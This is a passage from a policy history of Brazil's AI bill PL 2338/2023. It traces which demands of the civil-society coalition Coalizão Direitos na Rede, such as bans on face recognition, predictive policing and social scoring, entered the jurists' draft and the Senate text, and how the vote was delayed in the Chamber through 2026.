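The Senate's criteria for choosing a liability regime closely resemble those LAPIN proposed in June 2022: the type of AI, its risk and autonomy, and the nature of the agents involved. LAPIN wanted judges to choose the regime in each case, which is what Mulholland dislikes about the Senate's approach.

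The Chamber of Deputies may still change these articles. In June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report and Motta wanted agreement with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

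## What the coalition asked for instead, and what entered PL 2338

On 17 February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created a commission of eighteen jurists to draft a single text in place of PL 21/2020 and the two Senate bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. In its open letter of 23 February, Coalizão Direitos na Rede welcomed the commission but objected that it had no Black or Indigenous members and did not represent Brazil's regions. The coalition added that lawyers could not judge opacity, discrimination and levels of risk on their own, and that computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists should take part.

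CDR asked Pacheco to appoint more members to the commission. It also asked the jurists to set up thematic groups of specialists and to hold public hearings with gender and racial parity. The hearings took place, and the speakers included Silvio Almeida, one of Brazil's best-known Black jurists, who spoke in May about biased university selection. The commission also held an international seminar in June and received 102 written contributions. But its membership did not grow, and the final report that Senado Federal published in December 2022 still lists eighteen jurists. The report has chapters on the hearings, the seminar and the contributions, but none on thematic groups.

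In a letter of 18 April, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) made a smaller request, which also failed. It recommended that the commission consider PL 5691/2019, Senator Styvenson Valentim's bill for a national AI policy, alongside the original three bills because it covered many of the same issues. The final report deals only with the original three.

### The demands of June 2022

CDR's submission of 30 June criticised PL 21/2020, but it also set out what a better law should contain. Coalizão Direitos na Rede began with uses of AI whose harm is hard to avoid, reduce or compensate, and said the law should ban five of them:

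- face recognition in public spaces, because it is less accurate for some racial groups and feeds on data that racism has already skewed;
- predictive policing, which relies on the same kind of data and has no proven benefit for public safety;
- autonomous weapons, because people have little control over the decision to kill and nobody can be held fully responsible;
- emotion recognition, because there is no scientific basis for reading emotions from faces alone;
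- social scoring, which rates people's trustworthiness from their conduct or personality and can unfairly shut them out of ordinary life.

CDR expected other dangerous uses to appear, so it wanted the regulator to be able to add to the list.

The case against face recognition was almost entirely about policing. In discussing impact assessments, CDR cited a private company's plan to use face recognition in a metro as an example of a project that outsiders should help assess. A complete ban would have left nothing to assess, so CDR either had not decided how far the ban should extend or had not reconciled the two parts of its text.

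For systems that stayed legal, CDR wanted legally binding transparency duties instead of self-regulation. CDR said people should know that a system exists, how it uses their data, what effects it may have on them and how to contest its decisions. They should not have to work out for themselves how data had moved between several companies. CDR also asked for new rules on the right to an explanation and for a right to human review, which the LGPD's right to a review did not guarantee.

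CDR wanted anti-racism to be a legal condition of validity for funding, developing and using AI, not just a statement of values. It also wanted companies to identify and remove racist bias.

The most detailed proposal concerned algorithmic impact assessments, documented studies of the harm a system could do to people's rights. CDR recommended at least five occasions for them:

1. at the start of a project's design;
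2. after the developer finishes the system;
3. after any substantial change to it;
4. before an organisation buys or uses it;
5. at regular intervals afterwards.

CDR wanted assessments to cover effects on groups as well as individuals. It asked that civil society, academics and the people affected, especially marginalised groups, take part from the moment assessors begin identifying risks. Without outside scrutiny, it warned, assessments would merely formalise rule by experts. CDR also wanted the results made public, except for trade secrets. That exception fits poorly with its view, elsewhere in the submission, that intellectual property should not obstruct transparency.

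### What the Senate took up

The jurists delivered their draft on 6 December 2022. Pacheco filed it as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023 and kept their provisions on the points below, so the table covers the two texts together. The Senate made many more changes before passing the bill on 10 December 2024.

| CDR's position, June 2022 | Jurists' draft, 2022, and PL 2338 as introduced | Senate text, 2024 |
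|---|---|---|
| Ban face recognition in public spaces | Weakened: police may use it in three situations, with a court order and a specific federal law | Weakened: a ban on live use, with four exceptions |
| Ban predictive policing | Absent: high-risk, but legal | Partly adopted: a ban on assessing a person's or group's risk of offending |
| Ban autonomous weapons | Absent | Adopted, but systems solely for national defence are exempt |
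| Ban emotion recognition | Absent: a duty to inform the people exposed | Absent: high-risk, but legal |
| Ban social scoring | Weakened: covers public bodies only | Weakened: covers public bodies only |
| Explanation and human review | Adopted, with an exception for human review | Weakened: high-risk systems only |
| Binding transparency | Adopted | Adopted, with most duties on high-risk systems |
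| Explicit anti-racist duty | Partly adopted: a ban on direct and indirect discrimination | Partly adopted: a right to non-discrimination and to correction of bias |
| Impact assessments at five moments | Partly adopted: high-risk systems, with periodic updates | Partly adopted: high-risk systems |
| Regulator: undecided | An authority that the executive names | The data protection authority coordinates sectoral regulators |

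CDR did better on rights than on bans. Under the jurists' draft, anyone affected by an AI system could ask for an explanation of its decision, prediction or recommendation. The company had to answer free of charge within fifteen days, extendable once. Because the right covered recommendations, it would have applied to a loan applicant whom a bank employee refuses on a model's advice, a case that Article 20 of the LGPD misses. She could have learned the main factors behind the advice, contested it and requested human review. The company could refuse that review only if it proved that it was impossible, and then had to offer an effective alternative.

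The Senate kept these rights but limited them to high-risk systems. Companies therefore do not have to explain things like film recommendations, and a person's rights depend on how the law or a regulator classifies a system.

The jurists' draft amounted to a moratorium on police use of face recognition for continuous remote identification, because police could not begin until Congress passed a separate law. The draft's three exceptions would then have let them use it to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, to find victims or missing people, and to respond to a crime in progress. The Senate text drops the requirement for a separate law and adds a fourth exception, for recapturing fugitives and enforcing arrest warrants and other court orders. A system that searches for everyone with an outstanding warrant has to scan everyone who walks past, which is the kind of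 mass surveillance CDR had wanted to prevent.

The jurists classed predictive policing tools that estimate whether someone will commit a crime as high-risk, and the Senate went further and banned them. The Senate still allowed software that searches large data sets for patterns of crime, so police could use some of the systems CDR had in mind.

The draft's rules on impact assessments follow CDR's reasoning more closely than its timetable for them. Every supplier had to make a preliminary assessment of risk before putting a system on the market, but a full assessment was required only if the risk was high. That assessment continued throughout the system's life, with periodic updates that had to include consultation with interested parties, "even if in simplified form". The conclusions were public, subject to trade secrets. But the draft left participation in the first assessment to the regulator's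 discretion, when outsiders have the best chance of changing a design.

### Copyright, where CDR lost ground

CDR supported one part of PL 21/2020, the clause that let developers train AI on copyrighted material. It wanted to widen the clause by adding "and other intellectual works" after "texts", so that it clearly covered images. Its example was the immunologist Helder Nakaya, who had used photographs of parasites to train software that detects Chagas disease with ordinary microscopes. If such training needed permission, he would have had to find and pay the owner of every photograph. CDR pointed to exceptions in European and Japanese law and asked Brazil to allow the practice at least for research, development and innovation.

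It also argued that this could not hurt authors, because the software extracts information from a work and does not compete with the film, song or book. The argument holds for a system that recognises parasites, but it is much less convincing for a generative model, which can learn from songs and then produce competing ones. CDR wrote this five months before ChatGPT made the problem familiar to the public.

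The jurists adopted a narrower exception. It covered research institutions, journalism, museums, archives and libraries, and could extend to others in specific situations, as long as the purpose was not expressive. Four months later CDR endorsed the jurists' text as a whole, in practice accepting less than it had asked for, whether or not its position had changed. Its letter does not mention copyright, although Creative Commons Brasil, a member that works for freer use of creative works, signed it.

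The Senate went further in the authors' favour, moving away from CDR's stated position. Its text requires developers to disclose the protected works they used, lets owners refuse permission and provides for payment for commercial use. Research bodies, libraries, museums and schools keep an exception for non-commercial purposes. Nakaya's project would probably qualify if a public university ran it, but a start-up selling the same test might not.

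### How much of this was CDR's doing

CDR's arguments reached the commission. Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), a draft summary of the 102 contributions, quotes CDR first both among critics of the bill's definition of AI and among critics of a law made up of principles. Its author, the Senate adviser Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, was one of the commission's eighteen jurists. Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil, a CDR member, was another, so the coalition's thinking could reach the commission without a letter.

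But the same summary shows that many others held similar views. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights group, also thought the bills didn't protect rights adequately. Researchers at Mackenzie university objected that PL 21/2020 lacked means of enforcement, and the FGV group that had criticised the bill in 2021 repeated its objection about penalties. Some critics, however, were not independent of CDR. The research institute IP.rec, which the summary quotes separately, is a member, and another civil-society submission repeats CDR's passage on the definition almost word for word. The number of submissions therefore overstates how many groups reached the same conclusion separately.

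The European Union's proposed AI Act of 2021 is another possible explanation for much of the overlap between CDR's requests and the jurists' draft. It already banned harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by public authorities, and the jurists' three outright bans follow it closely. It also restricted live face recognition by police, with exceptions, and required organisations to tell people when they were exposed to emotion recognition. CDR cited the European proposal in support of its bans on manipulation and scoring. The jurists did not adopt CDR's requests on predictive policing, emotion recognition and weapons, which went further than the European proposal.

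The evidence of CDR's influence is stronger where the Brazilian draft departs from the European one. The jurists took their definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which CDR had relied on, and called racism a central inequality that the law had to take into account. They also let the regulator identify new prohibited uses, as CDR had asked, whereas the European proposal allowed updates only to its list of high-risk uses. CDR was not the only possible influence, however. Its member IRIS had cited the convention in its own submission, and several speakers at the June seminar had warned against copying foreign rules. On remote biometric identification, the jurists wrote that "multiple contributions" had pointed to its danger, but they did not name any of them.

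The later changes are even harder to credit to CDR. By December 2024 the final European law had banned some predictions of individual criminality, so the Senate had a recent model for its similar ban. It had no such model for its ban on autonomous weapons, because the European law does not cover military systems. That ban matches CDR's demand, but campaigners around the world had asked for the same thing for years. CDR probably helped to make the case for a law with rights and duties, as one of the more prominent voices in a larger group, but no single clause can be credited to it alone.

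### Defending the jurists' text

In an open letter of 14 April 2023, Coalizão Direitos na Rede dismissed PL 21/2020 as "a mere letter of principles" and asked senators to introduce the commission's text as a bill. The coalition thought this text balanced rights and innovation better than PL 21/2020 but still needed improvements, which it did not list. It also wanted the commission's report widely debated, so it was not supporting a quick vote. Pacheco filed the bill nineteen days later, and would probably have done so without the letter, since he had created the commission.

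Business associations, which preferred the Chamber's version, objected that the new text would burden companies and slow innovation. In their 2022 submissions, most private-sector contributors praised the Chamber's principles-based approach, according to Senado Federal's summary. They included the banking federation Febraban and the software association ABES. Brasscom wanted a narrow definition of AI to prevent excessive regulation. ABES praised PL 21/2020 for excluding simple automation, because otherwise the law might cover even spreadsheet formulas.

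This worry had some basis, because the jurists' definition no longer required a system to be able to learn and expressly covered approaches based on logic. But the heaviest duties fell on high-risk systems, and a spreadsheet would rarely be one. The text industry objected to also kept several of industry's own ideas. It allowed regulators to set lighter conditions for small companies and start-ups, provided for regulatory sandboxes, and treated a voluntary code of conduct as a sign of good faith. CDR called the supposed conflict between regulation and innovation a fallacy, but that is too sweeping, because assessments and documentation cost money even when they are worth it.

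### In the Chamber, 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 the Senate passed PL 2338, set PL 21/2020 aside, and sent the new bill to the Chamber of Deputies, which had passed the old one. According to press reports in 2025, Luisa Canziani, who had written the 2021 substitute, chaired the special committee on the bill, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro was rapporteur. CDR now had to persuade many of the same people it had failed to persuade four years earlier. In August 2025 it published briefings for deputies on AI.

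In early June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted the committee to vote by 9 June and the plenary by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week, citing the unfinished report, the talks with the Senate and a procedural block on the Chamber's agenda, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July the vote had slipped until after the October elections.

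On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 11 November, when he told a business conference in Brasília that ordinary legislation cannot keep pace with the technology and that the rules need flexible mechanisms so they can be updated often. Borges (2026), in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*, also quotes him as saying that people must not delegate their own responsibilities to machines.

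CDR and supporters of PL 21/2020 both argued for flexibility because AI was changing quickly. The bill's supporters wanted to legislate only principles, while CDR wanted to let a regulator add new bans. As of early December 2026, the Chamber has not voted on PL 2338.
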